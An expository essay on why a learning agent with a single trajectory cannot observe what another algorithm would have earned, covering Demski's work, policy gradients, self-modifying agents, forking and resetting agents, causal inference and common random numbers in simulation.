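# Simulation and self-copying as a way for digital agents to evaluate alternatives to their own algorithm

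## Why an agent with one life cannot see what another algorithm would have earned

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in observations, picks actions and receives scores, called rewards, for the results along the way. Thermostats, trading programs and people all count. An agent that acts in the world lives through one sequence of situations, actions and rewards, called its trajectory, and every reward on it results from what the agent actually did. What the agent would have earned by acting differently, or by being a different agent, is a counterfactual, which the agent never observes.

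Software seems able to get around this limit, because anyone with access to a program can copy it, change the copy, run both and compare the scores. A capable enough program could do this to itself. Whether this would show the agent what another algorithm would have earned depends on what information it lacks, which varies with what it wants to change.

A program that orders milk for a shop might order 40 crates on Tuesday. That order is an action. The program chose it by following a rule, such as "order 40 crates whenever fewer than 20 are left." A rule of this kind, which gives an action (or probabilities of actions) for every situation, is a policy. The program also revises the rule from time to time based on sales and waste. Its algorithm is the whole procedure that turns its experience into orders, including how it revises the rule.

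A different action on Tuesday is the easiest alternative to judge. If the milk ran out at four o'clock, a few more crates would probably have sold. A different policy is harder to judge because it would have changed the stock on every later day, and therefore the decisions the program faced. With a different way of learning, the program would have placed different orders from the first week, seen different sales figures and learned a different series of policies from them. Judging a way of learning requires seeing its results over a whole lifetime, and the program has had only one. The single-trajectory limit means that an agent in the world observes the results of only the one algorithm it ran.

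### Alexei and Emmy

Much of the standard theory obscures this limit by treating the agent as separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, illustrates this separation with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels. He can model the whole game, or every game he might be playing if he is unsure which one it is, and he never has to think about himself because the game does not contain him. Given a function that assigns a reward to each possible input, he simply chooses the input with the highest reward.

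Emmy acts in the real world. Alexei has a function that gives the result of each action he could take, but Emmy has only an environment that contains her, and her choice is a fact about that environment. She takes exactly one action. It is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others, because the others never happen and she has nothing that assigns them results. She is also smaller than her world and cannot store a complete model of it, so she cannot work everything out in her head as Alexei can.

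The function from agents to results can be defined from outside. Anyone can write down a decision problem, put one agent into it, then another, and see which does better. Demski and Garrabrant agree that this is easy from outside. But whoever does it has already divided the universe into an agent and an environment into which different agents can be placed, and making that division is most of the task. Emmy cannot observe the result of each choice she might make. An experimenter who puts two programs through the same test can compare their results, but each program has only its own.

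Emmy cannot derive the function directly from probability theory either. Calculating the expected result of an action, given that she takes it, involves dividing by the probability that she takes it. If she knows she won't, that probability is zero, so the expected result is undefined. Relying on logic alone can be worse. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that reasons by proof about its own behaviour can choose a five-dollar bill over a ten. The usual remedy in machine learning is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes every action at random with some small probability ε. This yields real data on the neglected actions if similar situations come up often enough and the agent can't predict when it is about to experiment.

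Even when an agent experiments, the data can mislead it about the value of a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the candidate's source code. A single random theft may go unpunished, since nobody could have predicted it and it is weak evidence of future behavior. But a settled disposition to steal would show up in the code, and the interviewer would reject the candidate. An agent that tried one unpredictable theft would therefore measure correctly what that theft earns but badly misjudge a policy of stealing, and more samples alone would not correct the error.

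### Selection and control

The difference between the experimenter and Emmy is an instance of a more general one. Demski (2019) argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use the word "optimisation" for two quite different processes, selection and control. His example of selection is simulated annealing, a search method that constructs a candidate solution (such as a set of weights for a neural network), scores it, and tries again. It can construct any candidate in the search space and gets direct feedback on each. The quality of a candidate does not depend on earlier ones, and only the final output counts, so bad candidates along the way do no harm.

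His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which follows only one path. Partial feedback from its sensors helps it steer, but the full result of a flight comes too late to guide it. Each correction also changes which corrections remain possible. One can judge a selection process by comparing its output with a random draw from the candidates. Judging the missile requires a comparison with flights that never took place, and somebody has to decide what those would have been.

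The multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown and unchanging odds, is near the border between selection and control. As in selection, every option stays available and as good as before, because past pulls don't alter the machines. Demski still counts it as control because each pull wins or loses real money, even when the gambler makes it only to learn about a machine's odds.

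Demski is not sure how to separate selection from control. His best candidate is that selection is offline, so only the end result matters, while control is online, so every outcome along the way matters. Natural selection is a counterexample, because it is surely selection, yet if it is either online or offline, it is online. He suspects that the two terms describe two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system, and says he is probably still somewhat confused. A chess program fits both descriptions, since it plays one line of moves in the match but searches through many internally. The search is only as good as its model of the game, and the program wins or loses by what happens on the board. The chess program's model is exact, which the milk program's would not be.

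The rough distinction between selection and control is good enough for learning algorithms. An engineer who trains twenty networks, each with a different learning algorithm, and keeps the best one is selecting among algorithms. A network that keeps learning while it serves customers is controlling, and it gets results only from its own algorithm.

### The gradient gap

Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into improvements to a strategy, and describes two obstacles for an agent that learns while it acts. First, the agent may take the critical action at time 12 and see the payoff at time 32, with nothing to connect the two. Second, even if every reward were labeled with the action that caused it, the agent would not know what the other actions would have earned, so it could not tell whether the reward it got was a good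 one.

Prediction has neither of these problems. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 30% and it rains. She can work out the score of every forecast she might have made, because the rain didn't depend on what she said. A forecast of 60% would have scored better, and 90% better still, so she knows which direction would have been an improvement. Demski loosely calls this direction the gradient. Suppose instead that the milk program orders 40 crates and earns the shop 200 euros. That result is consistent with 50 crates earning 230 euros and with 50 crates earning 150. The earlier guess that a few more crates would have sold on Tuesday came from a model of how shops work, not from the reward.

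Demski calls this the gradient gap. He claims that a learner has to get its gradients from a source that already has them, so learning to act splits into two jobs. The learner first learns to predict, where the direction of improvement is already available, and then uses its predictions to grade actions. He labels this part of the essay intuitive and conjectural, and it needs a qualification even for prediction. The outcome shows how other forecasts would have scored only if the forecast actually made did not affect it. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a map of an unfinished road, where the builders see the map and build the road to contradict it. Different maps then produce different roads, so the mapmaker, like an agent, sees only the result of the choice it made.

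Demski raises evolution as the exception. It improves policies directly, without a predictive layer, using the number of offspring each genome leaves as feedback. This works because many genomes exist at the same time and each gets its own result. A single animal can't use this feedback during its life, because the feedback operates through the animal's death and descendants.

### What a learner with one life can still do

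Agents do learn from experience, so the gap cannot be absolute. Many practical systems get around it by practising in an environment that a computer can run repeatedly. Demski calls this cheating because it presupposes a good model. The methods below use only a single trajectory, and each fills in the missing comparison by assuming something about the world.

#### Following a gradient that one cannot see

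Policy-gradient methods come closest to refuting the gradient gap, and the reason is a short piece of algebra. Let a policy take action *a* with probability μ(a), where the probabilities depend on some adjustable parameters, and let r(a) be the reward. The average reward is η = Σ μ(a) r(a), a sum over all actions. Its gradient with respect to the parameters is

∇η = Σ ∇μ(a) r(a),

which looks hopeless, since it contains the reward of every action. But one can multiply and divide each term by μ(a):

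∇η = Σ μ(a) · r(a) · ∇μ(a) / μ(a).

Each term now has weight μ(a), the probability of action a under the agent's existing policy. So the agent can act once and multiply its reward by ∇μ(a)/μ(a), which it can compute from its own policy. On average, the result equals the true gradient.

The gradient estimate is correct only on average, and a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose there are two actions, left and right, with rewards of 1 and 3, and the only parameter is the probability p of going right. The average reward is 1 + 2p, so the true gradient is 2, and the agent should go right more often. At p = 0.5, an agent that goes right estimates the gradient as 3/0.5 = 6. An agent that goes left estimates it as −1/0.5 = −2 and concludes that it should go left more often, because left gave a positive reward. The mean of 6 and −2 is 2, and averaging over a hundred repetitions reduces the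 typical error from 4 to 0.4. After only one repetition, the agent has an estimate of either 6 or −2 and can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

For a continuing stream of experience, Baxter and Bartlett (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, an older paper that went online in 2025, give an algorithm named GPOMDP. While the policy stays fixed, it updates two quantities at every time step t:

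z ← βz + ∇μ(a)/μ(a)

Δ ← Δ + (r·z − Δ)/t

Here z is a fading trace of the agent's recent actions, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it fades. The algorithm credits each reward r to all earlier actions, most heavily to the recent ones, and Δ is the running average of these credits. The agent needs only a single trajectory and storage for two numbers per parameter. It does not need to know the hidden state of the world.

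Baxter and Bartlett prove that Δ converges, and that its limit differs from the true gradient by at most C·τ·(1−β), where C is a constant and τ is the mixing time, roughly how long it takes for the starting point to stop mattering. When τ is large, β must be close to 1 to keep this error small, but the estimates get noisier as β approaches 1. The proof also assumes that, for each setting of the parameters, the agent and its environment settle into one long-run pattern of states regardless of where they start. Without an assumption like this, the sixes and the minus twos might not cancel.

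Demski and a commenter debated this point in the comments under his essay. In the original version, Demski had treated model-free learning as dependent on a simulator or on episodes, which are stretches of time, such as a single game, whose rewards are independent of what happens outside them. The commenter replied that REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method Ronald Williams published in 1992, could work without episodes by reinforcing every earlier action whenever a reward arrives, giving older actions less weight. The commenter did not expect that anyone could prove much about this variant. Demski first answered that the shrinking weights were themselves a crude, fixed model of which actions cause which rewards. He later came to see REINFORCE as a plausible counterexample, since undeserved punishments and rewards should even out in the long run, unless the method relied on some property of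 the environment such as ergodicity. In the revised essay, he says that it seems to rely on such a property.

The commenter's recipe is almost the same as GPOMDP, which keeps the policy fixed while it measures, so more can be proved than either side supposed. The proof supports both sides, because episodes are unnecessary but recurrence is required.

Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, gives the mildest definition of ergodicity for environments whose next state depends only on the present state and action. Such an environment is ergodic if some policy makes the agent visit every state infinitely often with probability 1, which means the agent can recover from any mistake. Hutter shows that an agent can then act at random for a long opening period, use the results to estimate how the world works, follow the best policy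 for that estimate from then on, and come close to the optimal average reward. A shop that can go bankrupt for good is not ergodic, because no policy visits both bankruptcy and ordinary trading infinitely often. Demski allows that the real universe may be ergodic in the strict sense, but its mixing time would then be so long that the estimates would become accurate only around the heat death, too late to be useful.

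Even a noise-free gradient compares a policy only with its immediate neighbours. It gives no information about whether a different β, step size or way of learning altogether, all of which are parts of the algorithm, would have served the agent better over its life.

#### Learning to predict the reward to come

In actor-critic methods, the agent learns both a policy, called the actor, and a critic, which estimates all the reward still to come from the current situation. An action gets credit if the estimate rises after it and blame if the estimate falls. This implements Demski's two-level scheme and removes the wait between time 12 and time 32, because the critic's new estimate is available at time 13.

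The judgement is a prediction, however, and for paths the agent has never taken it is an extrapolation. Baxter and Bartlett cite a worst case in which the critic's estimate of every state's value under the best policy is within ε of the true value, yet an agent that always moves to the state with the highest estimate falls short of the optimum by 2αε/(1−α). Here α is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. With α at 0.99, the shortfall is 198 times ε. To choose well, the agent needs a critic that ranks the available next states correctly, and a critic that is accurate on average can still misrank two options that are close in value.

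#### Trying every program, for longer and longer

Both methods so far adjust a policy in small steps. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber's *Optimal Direct Policy Search* (ODPS) instead goes through a list of all computer programs and treats each as a policy that maps the history so far to an action. It proceeds in epochs. In each epoch, it runs the first N programs for E episodes each, with a cap on the computing time per decision, and then uses the one with the highest average score for X episodes. N, E, X and the cap all grow without bound from epoch to epoch. E grows faster than N, so that the averages become reliable even as the number of programs increases, and X grows faster than N times E, so that the share of time spent on testing goes to zero. Under these conditions, the average reward converges to the best that any computable policy can achieve.

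A cut-down version of the method was tested in a small world of 49 states, where the agent sees one bit at a time and its actions backfire 30% of the time. The best policy was number 128 on the list of programs. Epoch n covered the first 10n programs, so the search first included this policy in epoch 13. The method did not identify it reliably until about epoch 20, when each candidate was getting enough trials.

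In ODPS, the task fixes how long an episode lasts, while the number of episodes per program and the computing time grow, so Demski's description of it as cutting life into longer and longer episodes isn't quite accurate. His main objection still holds. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber require every episode to end within a time of finite mean and variance, whatever the policy, and they equate this with the usual assumption of ergodicity. ODPS goes further than policy gradients in one respect, because a program that maps whole histories to actions can include a learning procedure, so the search does compare algorithms. But it starts afresh for each trial, and an agent whose whole life is the episode gets only one.

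#### Undoing changes after a bad period

*On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) starts from the opposite premise, that life is one-way, the environment cannot in general be reset, and learning has to draw on experiences that never repeat. Schmidhuber's agent can modify any part of its own behaviour, including how it makes modifications. It judges each change by the average reward per unit of time since the change, and undoes the changes that compare badly.

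Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, state the rule exactly. Before it changes itself, the agent records the time and its total reward so far, and stores whatever it needs to restore the old version. At a later checkpoint t it compares the latest surviving change, made at t′, with the one before it, made at t″ (or with the start of life if there is none). With R for total reward, the latest change survives only if

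(R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″)) / (t − t″).

Otherwise the agent restores the version from before t′ and applies the same test to the next change down.

Suppose an agent earns 100 points in its first 100 steps, changes itself, earns 60 in the next 50 steps, changes itself again, and earns 50 in the 50 steps after that. At step 200, it has averaged 1.0 points per step since the second change and 1.1 (110/100) since the first, so it must undo the second change. It keeps the first change because the average of 1.1 since then is higher than its lifetime average of 1.05 (210/200).

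Each surviving change always marks the start of a period in which reward comes faster than in the last, and this holds without any assumption about episodes or recurring states. But Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has only one training example for each change and has to assume that changes that have looked useful so far will remain useful. They promise neither the best policy nor any particular speed of improvement, and they see no way to justify keeping any change in a sufficiently irregular environment.

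Demski considers this real progress over ODPS and then breaks it with a simple example. Take any environment and subtract the time t from the reward, so that rewards sink steadily whatever the agent does. Some arithmetic shows how bad this is. Let the reward without any change be c − t, and let a change at time t′ improve it by d per step from then on. The average since the change exceeds the lifetime average by

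t′ · (d/t − 1/2),

which is positive only while t is below 2d. Whatever the change is worth, a checkpoint after time 2d undoes it. The same calculation with a reward that rises on its own gives the reverse result, and a harmful change passes the test if the agent waits long enough. Yet the subtraction treats every algorithm alike. The best algorithm in the original environment is still the best one in the altered environment, by the same margin. The rule fails because it compares the time after a change with the time before it, whereas the value of the change lies in the difference between the time after it and the same stretch of time without it.

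An agent could correct for the trend, but it would again need a model, this time of what its rewards would have been if it had not changed itself. Demski's benchmark here is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment, weights each by how well it fits the agent's observations, and plans accordingly. Its hypotheses include worlds in which rewards fall with time, so it can account for the trend. But AIXI is uncomputable, and as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the known proofs that it acts well assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. AIXI has to be larger than any world it reasons about, as Alexei is larger than his game.

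## Forking, resetting and training a successor: what copying adds

The methods above all work within a single lifetime of the agent. Whoever controls the agent's program can start another lifetime in four main ways, each of which reproduces a different part of the agent.

### Four operations

Suppose someone duplicates the milk program while it is running, including its ordering rule, its sales records and any half-finished calculation in memory. The duplicate, called a fork, starts out identical to the original and develops separately from then on. If the duplication includes the state of the random number generator, and the hardware is deterministic, two forks that receive the same inputs will place the same orders, so any difference between them must come from their inputs. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that forks AI agents by freezing a running process as a template and starting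 several children from it at once, each with a private view of the files.

Restoring a checkpoint brings back an earlier saved version of the agent. If the shop restores Monday's version on Friday, the program loses what it learned during the week, but the week's milk sales and the stock on the shelves don't change. Schmidhuber's agent restores itself in this way when it undoes a change to itself, and it gets back its old behaviour but not its old circumstances.

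An edited variant is a fork with something changed, such as the stock level that triggers an order or the speed at which the program revises its rule. It inherits everything the incumbent has learned, so running it can show whether switching now would be worthwhile, which is usually what the shop needs to know. It cannot show how the program would have done if it had used the new way of learning since its first week, because the sales records in the variant's memory resulted from the incumbent's orders.

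Training a successor from scratch is the way to study a whole lifetime of learning, but it reproduces only the recipe (the code, training data and settings), and the same recipe can produce quite different agents. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government to set taxes for 100 households, both with and without the option of paying a basic income. Each training run began from a random seed, a number that fixes all the chance events in the run. When the two versions shared a seed, the median difference in their average GDP was typically below 15% of the variation between seeds, so the seed affected GDP more than the basic-income option did. Sharma tentatively suggests that training settles into one of a few distinct tax regimes and that the seed largely determines which. This result comes from one simulator and one kind of change, but it shows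 why a single successor is weak evidence about its recipe. Comparing two recipes therefore takes several runs of each, which is expensive for large models and tempts developers to use small training runs as stand-ins.

### Two resets

For a fair comparison, both versions have to start from the same point in the same circumstances. This requires resetting both the agent and its environment, but copying the agent only makes it possible to reset the agent.

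Engineers who build agents out of language models constantly find that resetting one part of a system doesn't undo everything the agent did. Such an agent has a context, the record of its instructions, actions and results, and it acts on an environment of files, running programs and remote services. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the local files removes the report but leaves the database changed, and rewinding the agent's context doesn't undo the database update either.

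Their system handles remote services by recording a compensating action for each supported operation. For example, before it overwrites a database row, it saves the old values so it can restore them. This works well for a database, but it would work less well for an order to a dairy. The milk program could cancel the order, but the dairy would still have received both the order and the cancellation, and might treat the next order differently.

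Resetting only part of the environment causes trouble too. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes an agent that works with a database through a Python session. If an engineer branches only the database, the Python session keeps using stale information it had stored about the database. If the engineer branches only the Python session, one branch's experimental updates to the database show up in the others.

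*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that write software, which restores the environment *e* and the agent's context *h* together as a joint state *s* = (*e*, *h*). After every turn, the system saves the whole disk of the agent's virtual machine with the context from the same moment, and it can start new branches from any such pair. The method requires that each command finish before the turn ends and that no process keep running in the background, so that everything that persists between turns is on the disk.

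Without such a rule, equivalence is harder to guarantee. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a method for agents that operate graphical interfaces, which also saves running processes, including the browser's memory. The method closes existing network connections when it restores a saved state. According to the paper, its checks do not prove complete equivalence or guarantee the same future when outside services or asynchronous events are involved.

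These systems can reset the environment to the extent that it is a program on a machine they control. This may include an entire coding task run inside a virtual machine, but not the shop's customers.

Even where both resets are available, information can leak from one branch into the other. Liu and colleagues raised the share of tasks that the model Kimi K3 solved on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, from 72.3% to 98.2%. When an attempt failed, the same model read the record of the failure and the test results, chose a point to resume from, and wrote the first step of the new branch. Liu and colleagues say that their figures measure exploration with this kind of feedback, not the agent's unassisted performance. The method is a sensible way to find a solution, but it gives a biased estimate of what the agent would otherwise have done from that point, because the new branch starts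 with a hint that the old one lacked.

Reinforcement learning theory distinguishes several kinds of access to an environment, which *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out:

- With online access, the learner submits a policy, receives one trajectory from a random starting state, and then begins again.
- With a local simulator, it can also return to any state it has already encountered.
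- With a generative model, it can ask what follows any action in any state, visited or not.

The milk program in its shop has weaker access than any of these, since even online access includes a fresh start for every episode. Forking the program does not strengthen that access. Liu and colleagues' snapshots amount to a local simulator. How much a local simulator helps in general is less clear than one might expect. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that almost all research on learning algorithms had considered only online access, although simulators are widespread.

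### One unit, two treatments

Statisticians have a precise account of what the missing reset costs. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, considers a unit *u* that could receive either a treatment *t* or an alternative *c*. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u),

the difference between the results the unit would show under each. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. Her test score can reveal one of the two terms but never both. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and the single-trajectory limit is the same problem with an agent's algorithm as the treatment.

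Holland describes two general ways around it, both of which depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. One is what he calls the scientific solution. A person who flicks a light switch off and then on believes she has seen both results for the same room. She is assuming that the room would respond the same way at either moment (temporal stability) and that switching the light off doesn't affect the next trial (causal transience). An experimenter can instead use two units and assume that they would respond identically (unit homogeneity). Laboratory scientists prepare their samples carefully to make this assumption plausible, but they can't prove it.

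A fork is about as good a preparation as anyone could ask for, because an engineer can compare two copies bit by bit. But the result depends on the agent together with its surroundings, and the fork makes only the agent identical. Let *w* be the state of the world at the moment of the fork, and let V be the average total reward that a version of the agent would earn from there on. The quantity sought is

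V(variant, w) − V(incumbent, w),

with the same *w* in both terms. If the two versions actually start in different circumstances, w₁ for the incumbent and w₂ for the variant, then the observed difference is on average

V(variant, w₂) − V(incumbent, w₁) = [V(variant, w₂) − V(incumbent, w₂)] + [V(incumbent, w₂) − V(incumbent, w₁)].

The first bracket is the effect of the change, given w₂, and the second is the effect of the circumstances. Suppose the incumbent runs in a side-street shop and earns 200 euros a day, while the variant runs in a shop next to a station and earns 260. If the incumbent would have earned 250 by the station, then 10 euros of the 60-euro difference come from the variant and 50 from the location, and more exact copying would not remove the location's effect.

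The same equation covers a single shop that runs the incumbent for a month, restores the program's memory, and runs the variant for the next month. Restoring the memory removes the first trial's effects on the agent, but the comparison still requires temporal stability and customers who were unaffected by the first trial. Schmidhuber's rule failed when rewards declined over time because the second bracket was then negative regardless of the change's effect.

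Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, built an agent that tests changes on a copy without resetting the world. The agent searches for a goal on a grid where one cell contains "whisky", which permanently makes any agent that steps on it act at random most of the time. When the agent finds a cell that would modify it, it creates a clone that cannot make further clones and sends it onto the cell. The original stands still and records the clone's rewards for a fixed period, then deletes the clone. It accepts the modification only if the clone earned more on average than the original had earlier.

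This gave it an advantage over an ordinary learning agent. Another cell contained "soap", which erased everything an agent had learned. An ordinary learner could not learn to avoid the soap because that lesson was erased too, whereas the copying agent tested the soap on its clone and kept its own memory. Its way of judging the results was less reliable. It compared the clone's rewards with its own from an earlier period, and in one run the clone happened to do well after drinking the whisky, so the agent drank it too. The agent also kept refusing a camera that would have shown it more of the grid, because the clone had too much to relearn within the trial period. These trials used a small grid with a fixed goal, so circumstances changed little between the two periods. In a shop they would change more, which would make the comparison less reliable.

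Holland's other way around the problem, the statistical solution, estimates the average effect over many units instead of the effect on one. A chain with 400 shops could toss a coin for each shop to decide which version it runs. Good locations would then tend to be split evenly between the two groups, so the difference between the group averages would estimate the average effect of the change. But Holland warns that if the effect varies a lot between units, even a careful estimate of the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit. The owner of a single unusual shop faces this problem, and so does an agent that wants to know what a change would do from its own *w*.

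### Giving both versions the same luck

A simulator can start both versions from the same *w* any number of times. It can also give them the same random draws, so comparing them takes much less computation.

Consider a dispatch agent that assigns delivery vans and wants to compare two planning rules, A and B. The daily profit under each has a standard deviation of 100 euros, mostly because demand varies, and A is truly better by 5 euros a day. The agent wants to estimate this difference with a standard error of 1. For any pair of simulated days,

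Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If the simulator draws demand separately for each rule, the covariance is zero, so the variance of the difference is 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000. The standard error after *n* pairs is √(20,000/*n*), so reducing it to 1 takes 20,000 pairs.

Now suppose the simulator gives both rules the same orders each day, and their profits then have a correlation of 0.95. The covariance is 0.95 × 100 × 100 = 9,500, so the variance of the difference is 20,000 − 2 × 9,500 = 1,000, and 1,000 pairs are enough. Busy days raise both profits and quiet days lower both, so subtracting one profit from the other removes most of the variation.

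With 1,000 pairs of separately drawn days, the standard error would be about 4.5, nearly as large as the difference, and the worse rule would come out ahead in about 13% of such experiments. A firm that ran the rules in two real cities with unrelated demand would need 20,000 days, or nearly 55 years.

The 20-fold saving in the example agrees with Sharma's general formula. When both results have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, *r* runs with shared seeds give about as precise an estimate as r/(1 − ρ) independent runs. Five of the six correlations that Sharma measured in the tax simulator were above 0.9, and the other was 0.68. With 44 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a basic income on the Gini coefficient of wealth (a measure of inequality) was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing. An analysis that treated the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which leaves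 open whether inequality fell. Pairing helps only when the correlation is positive, and it makes the estimate less precise if days that suit one rule tend to be bad for the other.

Two simulations given the same seed can still face different random events. Most simulators draw all their random numbers from one stream. If rule A sends out an extra van and the simulator draws a number to decide whether it breaks down, every later number shifts by one place. The number that sets Wednesday's demand under B then sets something else under A. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) solves this for disease models by matching the random draw for every decision, person and time step. *PEGASUS*, an older paper on policy search that went online in 2013, uses a simulator that is deterministic once its random inputs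 are fixed, so an action in a given state always leads to the same next state.

Klein and colleagues compared their method with sharing a seed, using a simulation of a circumcision programme against HIV. Their method needed 24 times fewer simulations to estimate the number of infections averted after five years with a given accuracy. The reduction was only 2.3-fold after 20 years and 1.4-fold after 50. The random draws still matched, but by then the programme had affected most of the simulated people, so the two histories had become different. An agent comparing two ways of learning should expect the same decline as their histories diverge, so matching the draws helps least over the long horizons on which the algorithms differ most.

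The method also applies when the system being tested is random. A language model picks each piece of text by chance from a set of probabilities, so two identical copies can answer the same question differently. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, point out that someone who didn't know the copies were identical might need many answers to establish that neither is better. If both copies use the same random numbers, they give the same answers. For models that did differ, sharing random numbers reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same conclusions by up to 75% on standard benchmarks.

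Corvelo Benz and colleagues also found that sharing randomness leaves the average difference in score unchanged but can change the share of comparisons each model wins and, with more than two models, even the ranking. If the dispatch rules' profits follow a bell curve, A beats B on about 51% of separately drawn pairs of days and on about 56% of pairs with the same demand. Running more days doesn't close this gap, because each figure approaches a different limit. An agent therefore has to specify how runs are paired if it adopts whichever variant wins more often, but not if it compares average profits.

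So far, the dispatch example has run entirely inside the simulator. Shared demand removes the noise from the comparison, but if the simulated demand is unlike the city's, the agent gets a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Copies in the map and in the territory

A later refinement of Demski's distinction between selection and control separates search in territory, which compares things in the world, from search in map, which compares them in a model of the world. The standard example is finding the rock in a pile whose mass is closest to a reference weight without exceeding it. In a search in territory, someone takes the rocks one at a time to a balance, discards any that are heavier than the reference, and keeps the heaviest of the rest. In a search in map, they weigh every rock beforehand, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, run the same procedure on the numbers, and then fetch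 the chosen rock from the pile.

The procedure is identical in both cases, but it can go wrong in different ways. With the balance, she relies only on the balance, while with the spreadsheet she relies on the scale having stayed calibrated, on the entries being correct, and on finding the right rock at the end. But she can build the spreadsheet before she knows what the task will be, and reuse it for other tasks, such as finding the heaviest rock. Reuse works only if she recorded the property the new task depends on, so a table of masses wouldn't help her find the most beautiful rock.

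A copy of an agent can likewise run in a simulator or in the real world. The dispatch agent can try a thousand planning rules on the same simulated Tuesday. Trying them in the city requires no model of demand, but each trial takes a real day, and live copies may interfere with each other.

Some readers of the proposal doubted that search in map and search in territory are really distinct. One objected that a map is also a physical thing in the world, so the two searches differ only in where they store information. Another found the distinction useful but thought it left search itself unexplained. The objection about storage has some force for copies of software. A copy in a simulator is a real program running the same code as the original, so only its surroundings are modeled. A simulated trial is therefore a search in territory with respect to the agent and a search in map with respect to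 its environment.

This also helps assess a stronger claim made with the proposal, that counterfactuals exist only in models. That seems right for the milk program. But when Liu and colleagues restore a virtual machine and run two branches from it, both branches actually happen, and the tests that judge the final code run on the output of each. If the task takes place entirely inside the machine, the model has nothing further to get wrong. The distinction between map and territory matters for copies to the extent that the agent's rewards depend on things outside the machine.

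### Evolution also compares copies

Organisms also copy themselves, so copying alone does not separate digital agents from biological ones. In evolution, the variants compete in the real world, without a simulator. When a bacterium divides, it leaves two nearly identical cells, and a mutation in one of them makes it an edited variant. If the mutant grows faster, its descendants become more common.

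Evolution cannot reset the environment. Two sister cells end up in different places, so the fate of any one pair is weak evidence about the mutation. The comparison becomes informative only over many carriers in many circumstances. This resembles Holland's statistical solution, except that nobody assigns the mutations and each variant's surroundings include its competitors. The comparison measures an average across a lineage, which may not hold for any particular cell.

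The result also comes too late for the individual, as in Demski's account of evolution, and an animal's genome does not contain what the animal has learned. A young crow is closer to a successor than to a fork, since it develops from an inherited genome and has to learn for itself where the food is. In contrast, the milk program could read its copies' scores, switch to the better version while it is still running, and keep its sales records.

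Whether the program itself benefits from the switch depends on whether the edited version still counts as the same program. If the program's only aim is the shop's profit, that question doesn't affect which version it should choose.

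## Whether simulation removes the limit or moves it into the simulator

A simulator can run the incumbent and a variant from the same starting point as often as anyone likes. If it always returned what the world would have returned, an agent could find out what another algorithm would have earned, and the single-trajectory limit would be gone. The argument that the limit survives has four premises:

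1. To compare two algorithms, an agent needs the results of both.
2. A simulated result is only as good as the simulator that produced it.
3. The agent or its makers built the simulator from what they had observed.
4. A variant worth testing tends to reach situations that the incumbent never met, where observations are scarcest.

If all four are true, whatever the agent could not observe about other algorithms comes back as error in the simulator.

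Suppose the milk program has never ordered more than 40 crates, and the shop has often sold out. On those days the records show 40 sales, whether customers wanted 41 crates or 70. To test a variant that orders 60 crates, a simulator built from the records needs a figure for how many would sell. The records don't contain one, so the programmer has to assume it. If the variant then earns 250 euros a day in the simulator, the result mostly reflects that assumption.

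*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for a retailer that fits a simulator to past sales and uses it to compute its stores' orders. Refitting the simulator to each week's new sales may not help, because those sales come only from the orders the stores placed. Suppose a larger order starts out no better than the usual one, but its daily advantage grows by one euro each day as demand shifts. A store that never tries the larger order has lost out on 55 euros after 10 days and 5,050 after 100. Parikh and colleagues prove that the loss can grow with the square of time when conditions change only for an action that the store never takes. They also prove that while the simulator still describes the system correctly, no scheme for collecting more data beats following the policy that is best in the simulator.

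An agent that simulates its alternatives still depends on a model. Demski makes the same point in *The Credit Assignment Problem* by calling learning in a simulator "100% cheating". It is also the point of the last section's claim that counterfactuals exist only in models.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states part of this argument as a theorem. It studies agents that write machine-learning programs, where running a single candidate can take hours. To save time, some of these agents have a language model imagine how two programs would run, then run only the predicted winner. The paper proves that such a prediction can't be right more often than the best possible judgement from the same information, however long the model reasons. The proof assumes that the model gathers no new evidence about the real outcomes. The same limit applies to a simulator built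 from past observations, because running it a million times averages out the randomness inside the simulation but adds no observations.

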